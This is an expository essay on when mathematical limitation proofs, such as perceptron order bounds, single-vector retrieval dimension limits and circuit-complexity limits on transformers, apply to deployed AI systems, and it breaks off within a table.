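# When a Proof About Learning Systems Applies to a Deployed One

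## What a limitation proof says, and what it takes to apply it

A limitation result is a theorem that no system of a defined kind can do a defined task, either at all or within stated resources. The best known is Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no computer program can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Since the 1960s mathematicians have proved limitation results about machines that learn, and researchers have applied them to AI products. They have used theorems to argue that certain search engines must miss relevant documents, that language models must sometimes invent facts, that no method could learn human-level intelligence from data, and that no language model is conscious. Such an argument can fail even if the theorem is sound, because a theorem holds only for systems that meet its assumptions. Whether a particular product meets them is a factual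 question that needs its own evidence.

Most of the products in question are neural networks. A neural network consists of many simple units joined by connections, each with a numerical strength called a weight. Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, describes training as choosing a representative sample of inputs with their correct outputs and using an algorithm to adjust the weights when the network gives a wrong output. After training, the weights usually stay fixed while people use the network.

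A language model is a neural network that processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability of each possible next token. Software then picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Most language models are transformers, which have a fixed number of layers and let each position in the text draw information from other positions. The context window is the largest number of tokens the model can take into account at once. Users interact with a deployed system, which combines the model with a rule for picking tokens and often with search tools, memory, filters and other software, so a theorem about the model alone may not cover the whole system.

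### The form of the argument

An argument from a theorem to a product has three lines:

- Every system with property P has limit L.
- This system has property P.
- Therefore this system has limit L.

A mathematical proof can establish conclusively that any system with property P has a certain limitation. Whether a particular deployed system has property P is an empirical question, which people have to answer from design documents, code, measurements or the maker's own account.

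Property P also gives the theorem its content. As Minsky and Papert wrote in *Perceptrons* (1969), "If we do not make restrictions, we do not get a theory." Their book is the oldest famous case of a limitation proof about learning machines, and it shows how such a proof works and how far beyond its premises people can take it.

### Perceptrons and exclusive-or

The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt invented the perceptron, a learning machine. In Minsky and Papert's version, it classifies a picture in two stages. First, it computes a fixed set of features of the picture, each equal to 1 or 0. Then it multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the products, and outputs 1 if the sum exceeds a threshold. Training adjusts only the weights and the threshold.

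Take the smallest case, with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each of them 0 or 1, and no features between them and the output. The task is exclusive-or: output 1 when exactly one input is 1. Suppose some weights w₁ and w₂ and some threshold θ did the job, so that the unit outputs 1 exactly when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ > θ. The four possible inputs then impose four conditions:

| Inputs | Right output | Condition |
|---|---|---|
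| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 ≤ θ |
| 1, 0 | 1 | w₁ > θ |
| 0, 1 | 1 | w₂ > θ |
| 1, 1 | 0 | w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ |

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. Since θ is not negative, 2θ is at least θ, and so w₁ + w₂ > θ, which contradicts the condition in the bottom row. No weights work, so no training method will find any, however much data it uses.

Adding one more unit removes the difficulty. In a network that Olazaran gives, a hidden unit (one that sits between input and output) has weights of 1 and 1 and a threshold of 1.5, so it outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. The output unit receives the two inputs with weight 1 each and the hidden unit with weight −2, and its threshold is 0.5. Its sums for the four inputs are 0, 1, 1 and 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, so all four outputs are correct. The proof is still valid, but it doesn't apply to this network, which is not a single threshold unit.

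### What Minsky and Papert proved

Accounts that credit the book with a proof that perceptrons cannot compute exclusive-or leave out the condition that each feature depends on only one input. Minsky and Papert's perceptrons have features between the picture and the output, and a feature that depends on both inputs is the hidden unit just described. They defined the *order* of a perceptron as the largest number of points in the picture on which any one of its features depends, and asked what order a given task requires.

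For some tasks, each feature needs to check only a few points. A figure is not convex (it has a dent or a hole) if and only if it contains two points with a missing point on the straight line between them. Features that each check three points are therefore enough to tell whether a figure is convex, however large the picture.

To tell whether the number of black points in a picture is odd, a perceptron needs at least one feature that depends on every point, which is the most any task can require. Liu gives the proof in a guided reading of the book. Rearranging the points never changes the parity, so one can average the weights over all rearrangements and the perceptron will still be correct. The weighted total is then a polynomial in t, the number of black points. Its degree is at most the perceptron's order, the largest number of points that any one feature depends on. For the perceptron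 to be correct, the polynomial must cross the threshold each time t goes up by one. With n points there are n crossings, so the polynomial must have degree at least n.

A perceptron with a fixed limit on how many points each feature depends on also cannot tell whether a figure is connected, or all in one piece, once the picture is large enough. For a grid of 100 by 100 points whose edges wrap round, Minsky and Papert say it would need features that each depend on many hundreds of points, so it would hardly be combining local evidence.

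They proved a companion theorem for features confined to a small circle of the picture. It needs only four figures. Take a figure several circles long, so that no feature reaches both ends, and let it start out in two pieces. Changing the left end alone joins the pieces, and so does changing the right end alone, but changing both leaves two pieces again. Write T for the weighted sum minus the threshold on the original figure, a for what the change on the left adds, and b for what the change on the right adds. A correct machine needs

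T ≤ 0, T + a > 0, T + b > 0, T + a + b ≤ 0.

These are the same four conditions as for exclusive-or, with T in place of −θ, and they have no solution. Minsky and Papert pointed out that the argument involves neither learning nor probability. It therefore holds whatever method produced the weights.

The limit applies to this design, not to machines in general. An ordinary step-by-step program can easily decide connectedness. Liu describes one from the book, in which a small robot moves around the picture and needs to store only two locations at a time.

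### What they conjectured, and what people made of it

None of these theorems covers networks with several layers of trainable units. Olazaran quotes in full the short passage that Minsky and Papert wrote about such networks. They saw no reason to think that the perceptron's attractive features would carry over to a many-layered version. They presented this view as a guess, calling it an important research problem to explain or reject "our intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile".

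The guess had some basis in 1969. Engineers had known for years that extra layers could compute any logical function, but they had no way to train them. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford tried repeatedly to train two adjustable layers and gave up. Nils Nilsson, at the Stanford Research Institute, wrote in 1965 that nobody knew an efficient procedure. In the 1980s researchers found that back-propagation could train these layers, and neural networks with many trained layers are now the standard design. This proved the guess wrong but did not affect the theorems published with it, which are still true.

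Papert (1988), in *One AI or Many?*, was grudging about the revival of neural networks. He described an experiment in which a small multilayer network learned exclusive-or after 2,232 repetitions of its training cycle, and asked whether we should be more impressed that it learned or that it took so long. He also wrote that people had read his own book as proof that the neural-network approach was dead, when it had demonstrated "something much less". He conceded that the book had misled readers by suggesting that one-layer networks were the heart of the field.

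How much damage the book did is in dispute. Olazaran's chronology fits badly with the familiar story that it finished off neural networks for more than a decade. Widrow's group had moved to adaptive filters and antennas by about 1965 or 1966, after failing with multilayer training. By the same date the Stanford Research Institute group was short of money and ideas, and it turned to a robot project based on symbolic programming. Rosenblatt carried on, increasingly isolated. Olazaran still gives the book a part, as the "last push" in a controversy that was already going against neural networks. He argues that the sweeping reading of the book came from the way the controversy ended, and that the mathematics did not require it. Some of his evidence comes from interviews around 1989 with people who had lost the argument, and Papert had a book to defend, so neither they nor Papert are neutral witnesses.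 But Nilsson's complaint about training methods dates from 1965, which supports the view that the trouble began before the book.

Researchers at the time raised two distinct objections. Widrow said that Minsky and Papert had defined a perceptron so narrowly that they could prove it incapable of anything, while his own group was working on more complicated networks. He was denying that the systems people cared about had property P. David Block, a mathematician who worked with Rosenblatt, made a similar complaint in 1970, but he also asked whether parity and connectedness matter. He observed that people cannot see at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots, and Rosenblatt was trying to imitate human perception. On this second objection, the theorem may apply, but the limitation it proves is acceptable in a model of human perception.

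### When a premise fails

If Widrow was right about his networks, the proof did not apply to them, but they could still have had the same limit for some other reason. A proof that every system with property P has limit L leaves open whether a system without P has L. In 1969, nobody knew what multilayer networks could learn.

A network with a layer of trained hidden units falls outside Minsky and Papert's theorem about order. Yet *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) reports later work by Calude and colleagues in which parity causes exponential difficulties for networks with a single hidden layer. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that parity is easy for these networks just because the theorem doesn't cover them. Showing that a limit is absent takes positive evidence, such as a test or an explicit construction like the weights given above for exclusive-or.

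### Five kinds of premise

The premises of a limitation proof are easy to overlook. Brcic and Yampolskiy gathered more than forty theorems and conjectures about what AI, or any system that reasons or learns, cannot do, and concluded that some of the theorems "are too specific or have implicit assumptions that limit application". In the column of their table that records whether a result has a proof, several entries add a condition, such as "under perfect information and infinite speed", "under degenerate conditions" or "under strict assumptions". Yampolskiy had himself published some of the results that he and Brcic qualify in this way.

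It helps to sort premises by the evidence needed to check them. Some are about a system's design, such as how many layers a network has, what inputs each unit can use, and whether the machine can re-examine something it has already looked at. The limit on the order of a perceptron is one of these, and a wiring diagram or the source code will usually show whether a machine meets it.

Others concern resources, such as time, memory, the number of units or the precision of the weights. A perceptron can compute parity if it is allowed a feature that depends on every point. Liu works through another theorem from the book, which covers perceptrons whose features each test whether every point in a given set is black. For the weighted sum to be at least 1 when the count is odd and at most 0 when it is even, some weight must have a size of at least 2ⁿ⁻¹ for a picture of n points. That is 524,288 for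 20 points and a 121-digit number for 400. A machine can therefore be able to compute parity in principle but not on any real hardware. Asymptotic claims about resources also cause confusion, because they describe growth as inputs become arbitrarily long and may imply nothing about the lengths that anyone uses.

A third group concerns the training data. Brcic and Yampolskiy cite a theorem by Armstrong and Mindermann that one cannot infer both what a person wants and how the person plans from their behaviour, even if one always prefers the simplest explanation. The theorem is about a learner that has only behaviour to learn from, so it would not apply to one that also made assumptions about how people plan.

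A limitation proof also depends on the task, or the distribution of cases, meaning which inputs count and how often each occurs. David Wolpert's "no free lunch" theorems establish that all learning algorithms perform equally well on average if every possible problem is equally likely. Real problems have structure, and once a theorem allows for structure, some algorithms perform better than others. Many limitation results are worst-case claims, which guarantee that the system fails on some input but don't establish how it performs on typical ones.

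The easiest premise to miss in a limitation proof is the definition of its key term, because that term is often an ordinary word used in a narrower sense. One result in the survey is that an intelligent system cannot always explain its decisions, where an explanation is a proof that must be both completely accurate and comprehensible. Another is that nobody can predict what a superhuman system will do, where prediction means getting its specific actions right precisely and consistently. Brcic and Yampolskiy remark that imperfect but good enough predictions remain possible. The theorem that humans cannot control such a system concerns "explicit control", in which the system takes expressed wishes literally. Brcic and Yampolskiy note that the same proof would rule out explicit control over any sufficiently complex agent, including a human, and even a person's explicit control over himself.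 These theorems do not establish the same limits for the everyday senses of "explain", "predict" and "control".

### The premise table

A premise table lists each premise of a theorem beside what the documents show about a given system, and marks the premise as met, not met, undisclosed, or impossible to settle from documents. Rosenblatt's Mark I machine is a simple example. Olazaran gives its dimensions, and the theorem to apply is the parity theorem.

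| Premise | Kind | What the record shows | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| The output depends on one weighted sum of feature values and a threshold | Design | 512 feature units feed 8 output units of this type | Met |
| No feature depends on every point of the picture | Design | Each feature unit receives at most 40 of the 400 inputs | Met |
| Success means the right answer on every possible picture | Task | The operator decides which pictures to show | Not a matter documents can settle |

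The table has no rows for resources or training data because the theorem has no premises about either. It holds for weights of any size, however they were obtained. Parity on 400 points needs order 400 and the Mark I had at most 40, so the machine could not have given the right parity for every picture on its grid. The theorem does not rule out success on a small selection of pictures chosen by an operator.

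Few modern cases are as clear. Rosenblatt's wiring is on record, but companies that sell AI systems keep much of their design private, apart from what disclosure rules require them to publish, so the mark "undisclosed" is often needed.

### The program on paper and the machine on the desk

Even a complete set of documents describes a design, while the system in use is a physical machine. The philosopher James Fetzer used this difference to criticize program verification, the practice of proving mathematically that a program does what its specification requires. In *Program Verification*, Fetzer (1988) argued that the idea relies on an ambiguity between algorithms and the programs that run on computers. An algorithm is a logical structure, so one can prove things about it. A running program is a causal model of that structure, and deduction cannot establish how a physical object will behave.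 He concluded that verification could not, even in theory, provide a completely reliable guarantee of performance.

Fetzer's article made computer scientists furious. In *Editorial Process Verification*, a letter to the journal that had printed it, his critics denied that the article was a serious scientific analysis and replied that verification had never aimed at an absolute guarantee. In *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, Paulson (2025) is still puzzled that a trained logician could argue as Fetzer did. He writes that every proof about a real system rests on assumptions, such as that nobody can break the encryption, and that engineers have to address each one somehow, though not necessarily with another proof.

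The critics seem right about the practice. If nobody claims certainty about the hardware, Fetzer's conclusion is true and does little harm. But the gap he described affects proofs of what a machine cannot do as well as proofs of what it will do.

Even a limitation proof may not apply to a physical machine. The proof that a single threshold unit cannot compute exclusive-or covers all real numbers as weights, so it covers the coarser set that a chip can store. But it also assumes that the machine adds correctly. Many processors keep small whole numbers in eight bits, which hold values from −128 to 127, and on some of them a sum that is too large wraps round to the negative end. On such a processor, a single threshold unit with two weights of 100 and a threshold of 50 does compute exclusive-or. With one input on, the sum is 100 and the unit outputs 1. With both on, the sum should be 200, but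 the processor stores −56, so the unit outputs 0. With neither on, the sum is 0 and the unit again outputs 0.

The mathematics is correct, but a premise about arithmetic that nobody had thought to write down failed. Paulson's advice covers this case. If an engineer checks that no weight on the chip exceeds 63 in absolute value, the wrap-round cannot happen and the proof applies again.

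## Search systems that give each document one vector

Many search engines now rank documents using an embedding model, a neural network that turns a text into a vector. A vector is a list of d numbers, where d is its dimension. The search system computes one vector for each document in advance and stores them in an index. When a query arrives, the model turns it into a vector too, and the system returns the documents whose vectors have the largest inner products with it. The inner product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries. Developers train the model so that a query's vector has a large inner product with the vectors of documents that answer it.

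*On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (Weller, Boratko and colleagues, 2025) derives a limit on what a search system can return when it represents each document as one vector of d numbers. The limit depends only on d, so the main premise to check is the value of d. This is unusually easy, since makers of embedding models normally publish d because customers have to store that many numbers for every document.

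### Four documents on a line

Suppose d = 1, so each document is a single number, and four documents have the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4. A query is also a single number, and a document's score is the product of the two. Every positive query ranks 4 and 3 highest, and every negative query ranks 1 and 2 highest. The system can therefore return only two of the six possible pairs as its top two. Choosing other numbers for the documents would not help, because only their order matters.

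With d = 2, all six pairs become possible if three documents are at the corners of an equilateral triangle and the fourth is at its centre. A query is then a direction, and documents further along it score higher. If the query points towards a corner, that corner and the centre score highest, and if it points directly away from a corner, the other two corners do.

Five documents are too many for two dimensions. Among any five points in a plane, with no three on a line, some four form a quadrilateral without dents. Call its corners A, B, C and D in order, and let X be the point where the diagonals AC and BD cross. Scores change evenly along a straight line, so X's score lies between those of A and C and also between those of B and D. If A and C both outscored B and D, then X would have to score higher than itself. No query can therefore return A and C as its top two. (If three points do lie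 on a line, the outer two cannot both outscore the middle one.)

### Sign rank

The general result uses a table with a row for each query and a column for each document. An entry is +1 if the document is relevant to the query and −1 if it is not. The system's scores form a table of the same shape. The rank of a table is the smallest d for which each row and each column can be given a vector of d numbers so that every entry is the inner product of its row's vector and its column's vector. The *sign rank* of the relevance table is the smallest rank of any table with the same signs in the same positions.

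Weller and colleagues proved that if the relevance table has sign rank r, the smallest dimension in which every query ranks its relevant documents above all the others is either r or r − 1. If vectors of d numbers rank everything correctly, each query has a cut-off between its relevant and irrelevant scores. Subtracting that cut-off from the query's row of scores makes the signs match the relevance table and raises the rank by at most one, so r is at most d + 1. Conversely, some table of rank r has the right signs, and vectors of r numbers can produce that table as their scores.

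Tables can have arbitrarily high sign rank, so for every d there is some set of relevance judgments that no d-dimensional model can reproduce. This applies to every product that keeps one vector per document, but it proves only that such a set exists. Weller and colleagues say that they cannot prove in advance which types of query will fail, and that they have no result for systems that may make some mistakes.

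For many ordinary tasks, the required dimension is small. If no query has more than k relevant documents, 2k dimensions are enough, however large the collection. When k = 2, each document gets a different number t and the vector (t, t², t³, t⁴). The query for documents a and b comes from the expression −(t − a)²(t − b)², which is zero for those two and negative for every other document. Multiplied out, the expression is a sum of multiples of t, t², t³ and t⁴ plus a constant. The multiples form the query vector, and the constant can be dropped because it shifts all scores equally. For documents 1 and 3, the query is (24, −22, 8, −1), and documents 1 to 4 score 9, 8, 9 and 0, so the search returns 1 and 3, which no query could do if each document's vector were t alone.

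*On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings* (S, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses a slightly looser bound from earlier mathematics, 2k + 1, to argue that dimension alone cannot explain the failures Weller's group reported. *ℝ²ᵏ is Theoretically Large Enough for Embedding-based Top-k Retrieval* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) proves that the minimum dimension grows with k, not with the number of documents, for inner products and two other common similarity measures. A model with 1,024 dimensions can therefore reach the exact limit only if some query has more than 512 relevant documents.

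Tasks with very many relevant documents can require vectors of much higher dimension. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (2026) describes a family of relevance tables, controlled by a number m, for which a single-vector system needs a dimension that grows exponentially in m. Its proof uses an AND of ORs that Minsky and Papert analysed in *Perceptrons*.

### Room for error

The four-dimensional construction would be useless in a real index. With a million documents, t⁴ reaches 10²⁴, while the scores of a right and a wrong document may differ by only 1. A 32-bit floating-point number keeps about seven significant digits, so rounding would erase that difference. *What Limits Does Quantization Place on Dense Top-k Retrieval?* (Okajima and Yoshida, 2026) studies how such rounding affects the bounds that do not depend on collection size.

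A practical system needs a clear gap between right and wrong answers. Scale all vectors to length 1, and require every relevant document to score at least m and every other at most −m. The 2026 version of Weller's paper gives a bound for this case, which Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026), in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, restate. If every set of k out of n documents must be retrievable, then

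d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/m),

where C(n, k) is the number of such sets. The reason is that two queries with different answers must be at least 2m apart, and only so many points that far apart fit on a sphere in d dimensions. With a gap of m = 0.1, retrieving every pair from a billion documents takes at least 17 dimensions by this formula.

That is a minimum, and it may not suffice. But Bangachev and colleagues also proved that a dimension proportional to k log n is enough to get close to the largest gap possible in any dimension, so the required dimension grows very slowly with the size of the collection. This result is asymptotic, and the constants in the proof are too large to certify any particular product.

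### The extrapolation to large collections

Weller's group drew a much more pessimistic conclusion from an experiment. They created n document vectors and one query vector for every pair of documents, using no text and no language model. They adjusted the vectors directly by gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes that reduce a measure of error called the loss. For each vector dimension d, they added documents one at a time until the procedure no longer reached 100% accuracy.

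They ran this only for small values of d and fitted a cubic curve to the breaking points. Extended to the sizes that products use, the curve puts the breaking point at 500,000 documents for d = 512, 4 million for d = 1,024 and 250 million for d = 4,096. They concluded that even the largest embeddings cannot represent all combinations of documents in a web-scale collection. They considered free optimization the best case, and argued that real models must fail wherever it does.

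The theorem does not support that inference, because an optimizer can fail to find vectors that exist. For d = 4, the fitted formula gives about seven documents, although four dimensions are enough for any number. Bangachev and colleagues repeated the experiment and got similar results with InfoNCE, the loss that Weller's group had used. With the sigmoid loss, training succeeded in close to five dimensions almost regardless of the number of documents. The cubic curve therefore describes a particular training method. Weller's group had partly allowed for this. A footnote to their introduction limits one claim to "current optimization techniques", and they had tried two other losses and found them worse. InfoNCE is used in practice, so the curve may still be informative about models trained with it.

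The extrapolation also assumes that users will want every possible pair. Weller's group defend this by pointing to queries that join unrelated topics, such as "Novels from 1849 or George Sand novels". That query comes from QUEST, a test collection of 325,000 documents with 20 relevant documents per query. It has 3,357 queries, while the number of possible sets of 20 is about 7 × 10⁹¹. The tests can fairly be criticized for sampling so few combinations, but a system can be very useful without covering them all. Bangachev and colleagues mention DPR, a 768-dimensional system that performs well on about 20 million passages, more than ten times the breaking point the curve gives for that dimension.

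### The LIMIT dataset

To test real models, Weller and colleagues built a dataset called LIMIT. Each document is a short text about an invented person and the things that person likes, and each query asks who likes one particular thing. Each query has exactly two correct answers. The full version has 50,000 documents and 1,000 queries, but all the correct answers come from 46 documents. Those 46 form 1,035 pairs, and the queries cover nearly all of them. A small version contains only those 46 documents.

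The tests covered six embedding models with dimensions from 1,024 to 4,096, including Google's Gemini Embeddings, Qwen 3 Embeddings and GritLM. They measured recall, the share of relevant documents that appear within a given number of top results. On the full version, every model's recall was below 20% even within the top 100 results. On the small version, the best model found less than 60% of the relevant documents in its top two results.

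BM25, a standard formula from older keyword search, did far better and came close to a perfect score. It rewards documents for containing the query's words and gives rare words more weight. One can treat BM25 as a single-vector system with an entry for every word in the vocabulary, and Weller's group attribute its success to this very high dimension. But the queries also share a word with the right documents, and BM25 is designed to reward such matches. GTE-ModernColBERT, which keeps a separate vector for each token, scored well above the single-vector models but did not come close to solving the task.

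### Dimension or training

These results shocked people who build search systems, and some commentators conflated them with the theorem. *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026), a survey, cites the failures on LIMIT as evidence that the bound is valid, but the bound is proved and doesn't depend on benchmark results. VentureBeat's *New DeepMind study reveals a hidden bottleneck in vector search* quotes advice to developers that a system which keeps finding only one of several relevant documents is clearly hitting the geometric limit, but a system can miss documents for many reasons.

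The tested models have enough dimensions to represent LIMIT. If each of the 46 documents has its own axis and all the others share a 47th, a query for two documents can point equally along their two axes. Both then score about 0.71, and every other document scores zero. This takes 47 dimensions, while the smallest tested model has 1,024. Weller's free optimization handled the small version in 12.

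The researchers had reasons to suspect that the number of dimensions limited the scores. Scores rose with dimension, including when they shortened the vectors. Fine-tuning (further training) on similar queries about other things raised recall in the first ten results only from near zero to 2.8%, which suggested that unfamiliar material was not the cause. Scores jumped when they rebuilt the dataset so that the queries covered fewer combinations of the same documents. E5-Mistral found 40.4% of the right documents in its first 100 results on an easier version, but 4.8% on the dense version, which covered more combinations. This is good evidence that dense combinations are hard for trained models, but it does not show whether the right vectors are missing from the space or the models fail to produce them.

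Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, tested this directly. They kept the document vectors from two existing models fixed and searched, for each query, for any vector that would rank the right documents first. On LIMIT, they found one for every query with both DistilBERT, a small model with 768 dimensions, and Qwen3-Embedding-4B, which has 2,560. The table gives the share of right documents in the top two.

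| LIMIT, top two results | DistilBERT | Qwen3-Embedding-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Best query vectors found by search | 100% | 100% |
| The model's own query vectors | 0.2% | 1.5% |
| After fine-tuning, on the training queries | 43.9% | 100% |
| After fine-tuning, on new queries | 4.5% | 6.8% |

Qwen3 learned the training queries perfectly but failed on new ones about the same 46 documents. After the same kind of training, GTE-ModernColBERT scored 99.8% on new queries. Wikum and colleagues suggest that its token-by-token comparison makes word matching easier to learn, but they warn that a better fine-tuning method might narrow the gap. Even so, their search found vectors that the theorem would have to rule out to explain Qwen3's failure.

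Wikum and colleagues also proved a limitation result for an artificial task in which each query is a random set of keywords, and the right documents depend on whether the query contains an odd or even number of words from certain hidden groups. A small network can compute perfect query vectors for this task. But a learner that receives only averages over the training data, each with limited accuracy, needs exponentially many of them to beat random guessing. The result depends on this restriction, because a learner that can use individual examples can quickly solve the task as a set of simultaneous equations. Ordinary gradient descent meets the restriction only under conditions on precision and batch size, and Wikum and colleagues call the task contrived. The proof makes it credible that a good query encoder can exist but be impractical to learn, though it doesn't establish that this happened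 on LIMIT.

Dimension may matter more for other datasets and tasks. Of the 20 datasets that Wikum and colleagues examined, the one with by far the lowest ceiling was about COVID research, where a query typically has around 500 relevant documents. The best vectors they could find recovered 49% of these with DistilBERT and 74% with Qwen3. Both figures are lower bounds, as a better search might find better vectors. *The Voronoi Bottleneck* (2026) reports a manual analysis of 500 failed retrievals in a study of product search, and attributes 40.2% of them to insufficient dimension. That figure needs a check like the one Wikum and colleagues ran, because it is hard to tell by inspection alone whether a suitable vector cannot exist or the model failed to produce it. *Provable Accuracy Collapse in Embedding-Based Representations under Dimensionality Mismatch* (2026) proves that accuracy on a different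 task, judging which of two items is closer to a third, can fall almost to chance when d is below a fixed fraction of the dimension that the data require.

### Three models and a re-ranker

The premise table below covers the three models that Wikum and colleagues describe in most detail. All three are available to download, and a search company could build any of them into a product.

| Premise | Kind | DistilBERT | Qwen3-Embedding-4B | GTE-ModernColBERT |
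|---|---|---|---|---|
| One vector per query and per document | Design | Met: 768 numbers | Met: 2,560 numbers | Not met: one vector per token |
| The score is the inner product of those two vectors | Design | Met | Met | Not met: it adds up the best match for each query token |
| LIMIT needs more dimensions than the model has | Resources and task | Not met: 47 are enough | Not met: 47 are enough | Does not arise |
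| Users' own queries need more dimensions than the model has | Resources and task | Not a matter documents can settle | Not a matter documents can settle | Does not arise |

The theorem does not cover GTE-ModernColBERT, but that alone does not show that the model lacks the limit. *Multi-Vector Embeddings are Provably More Expressive than Single Vector Embeddings* (2026) notes that Weller's group suggested multi-vector models as a way to avoid the limit but did not prove that they are more powerful. That paper and *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* both prove a separation between multi-vector and single-vector models.

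A finished product may fail the second premise even when its embedding model meets it. Many search systems use the embedding model only to pick a list of candidates. A second model, the re-ranker, then processes the query together with each candidate and sets the final order. Its scores need not be inner products of two short vectors, so d no longer limits their rank, and the theorem no longer applies to the results that the user sees. If a company does not disclose whether its product uses a re-ranker, the product's mark is "undisclosed", whatever the embedding model's documentation contains.

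In the one-dimensional example, re-ranking weakens the limit but does not remove it. Suppose the first stage passes its top three of the four documents to a perfect re-ranker. It passes documents 2, 3 and 4 for a positive query, and 1, 2 and 3 for a negative one. The system can now return five of the six pairs instead of two. It still cannot return the pair 1 and 4, because those documents never reach the re-ranker together.

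Weller's group gave Gemini 2.5 Pro, a large language model, all 46 documents of the small LIMIT and all 1,000 queries at once, and it answered every query correctly. It needed no first stage to select candidate documents, because the whole collection fit in its context window. The group notes that this method requires too much computation for large collections. On the full LIMIT, the embedding models they tested placed fewer than 20% of the right documents in the first 100 results, so even a perfect re-ranker given those 100 would miss more than 80%.

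## Circuit-complexity limits on transformers

The limit on embedding models depends on the length of a vector. For transformers, theorists have proved limits that depend on the number of layers. A transformer puts every input through the same stack of layers, so a longer text gets more computation side by side but no more steps in sequence. Researchers have used circuit complexity, the study of what networks of logic gates can compute, to argue that such a stack cannot solve certain step-by-step problems at every length. (Varin and Vishal Sikka's 2025 argument that language-model agents must fail on hard tasks concerns total running time instead.)

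### Threshold circuits and the class TC⁰

A circuit is a network of gates without loops. Each gate takes in one or more bits (0 or 1) and outputs one bit. A NOT gate reverses its input, an AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, and an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one input is 1. A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. It is a threshold unit, as in a perceptron, with equal weights, and circuits that use majority gates are called threshold circuits. A circuit's size is its number of gates. Its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output, which is how long the circuit takes to run if gates work in parallel whenever they can.

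A circuit has a fixed number of input wires, so handling inputs of every length takes a family of circuits, one for each length n. A problem is in the class TC⁰ if some family of threshold circuits solves it with the same depth for every n and a size that grows no faster than a fixed power of n. The results below also require that a single simple rule generate every circuit in the family. Without majority gates the class is AC⁰, which is provably smaller because AC⁰ circuits cannot compute majority.

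Parity is in TC⁰, although a perceptron needs a feature that depends on every point to compute it. For each k from 1 to n, the circuit has a gate that outputs 1 when at least k of the n inputs are 1. (A majority gate with some extra inputs fixed at 0 or 1 does this.) For each odd k, an AND gate combines the gate for k with the negation of the gate for k + 1, so it outputs 1 when exactly k inputs are 1. An OR gate over all these AND gates gives the parity. The circuit has four levels for any n and uses about 2n gates.

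### Why a transformer fits inside

The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) sketches the usual proof, which replaces each part of a transformer with a small circuit. At each position in the text, a layer computes a score for every position it can draw on. It turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, takes the weighted average of the vectors at those positions, and passes the result through a small feed-forward network that works on one position at a time.

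Suppose every number in this computation has at most c log₂ n bits, for some constant c. This is called *logarithmic precision*. For a text of 262,144 tokens, log₂ n is 18. Each score depends on a fixed number m of these numbers, which have at most n^(mc) possible combinations of values. A polynomial-size table can therefore list the score for every combination, and a circuit can look it up in constant depth. The feed-forward network can be computed the same way. Only the average involves all n positions, and majority gates can add n numbers of this size in constant depth. Each layer therefore adds constant depth, and the number of layers does not depend on n, so the whole transformer is in TC⁰.

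William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal, who wrote much of this literature, proved in *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* (2022) that any log-precision transformer that classifies texts can be expressed as a single logical sentence. The sentence may use "for some position", "for every position" and "for at least half of the positions". For example, a text consists of some a's followed by equally many b's if at least half of its positions hold a, at least half hold b, and no b comes before an a. They note in a footnote that the proof no longer works if the model can generate tokens that become part of its input.

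### Five people in five rooms

The standard example of a problem outside TC⁰ is tracking a sequence of permutations. Suppose five people are in five rooms, each line of a document says who swaps rooms with whom, and the task is to work out where everyone ends up. There are 120 possible arrangements, and the order of the swaps matters. The obvious method is to update the arrangement line by line, which takes as many successive steps as there are lines.

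Working in parallel is faster. One can combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, each pair giving a single permutation, then combine those permutations in pairs, and so on. A list of 1,000 swaps takes ten rounds. The number of rounds still grows in proportion to log n, where n is the length of the list. This problem is in NC¹, the class of problems that circuits can solve in depth proportional to log n when each gate has at most two inputs.

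David Barrington proved in 1989 that composing permutations of five items is *complete* for NC¹, which means a simple translation turns any problem in NC¹ into this one. If TC⁰ circuits could track five people, the two classes would be equal. The standard conjecture is that they differ, but nobody has proved it, so the limitation result is conditional. If TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, no transformer with fixed depth and logarithmic precision can track five people through lists of every length. Kolaitis and Sengupta point out that it is even open whether TC⁰ equals the class of all problems solvable in polynomial time. A few limits need no conjecture. For example, Merrill and Sabharwal's logic paper rules out computing the permanent of a matrix of zeros and ones.

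With four people, the problem is inside TC⁰. The 24 arrangements of four items break down into four counters, three that count modulo 2 and one that counts modulo 3, where each counter's steps may depend on the counters before it. Updating each counter is a problem like parity, which fixed depth is enough to solve. Mathematicians call a group of permutations *soluble* if it breaks down this way, and the group of all permutations of five items does not.

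### What happens when a premise changes

The theorem has five premises:

- The number of layers does not grow with the input.
- Numbers have at most a constant times log n bits.
- Inputs can be of any length.
- The layers combine positions by a stated form of attention.
- The model answers straight after reading, without intermediate tokens.

Two forms of attention matter here. Deployed models use *softmax* attention, which gives each position a weight proportional to e raised to its score, so every position gets some weight. *Averaging hard attention* splits the weight equally among the positions tied for the highest score and gives the others none.

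The table draws on the survey and two papers by Merrill and Sabharwal, *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) and *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025). L is the class of problems solvable with working memory proportional to log n, P is the class solvable in polynomial time, and TCᵈ is like TC⁰ but with depth proportional to (log n)ᵈ instead of constant depth.

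| Transformer | What it can solve | Form of attention |
|---|---|---|
| Same number format for every n | Only problems in AC⁰ | Softmax or averaging hard |
| Logarithmic precision | Only problems in TC⁰ | Softmax or averaging hard |
| The same, with about log n intermediate tokens | Only problems in L (in TC⁰, according to the survey) | Softmax for the survey's tighter limit |
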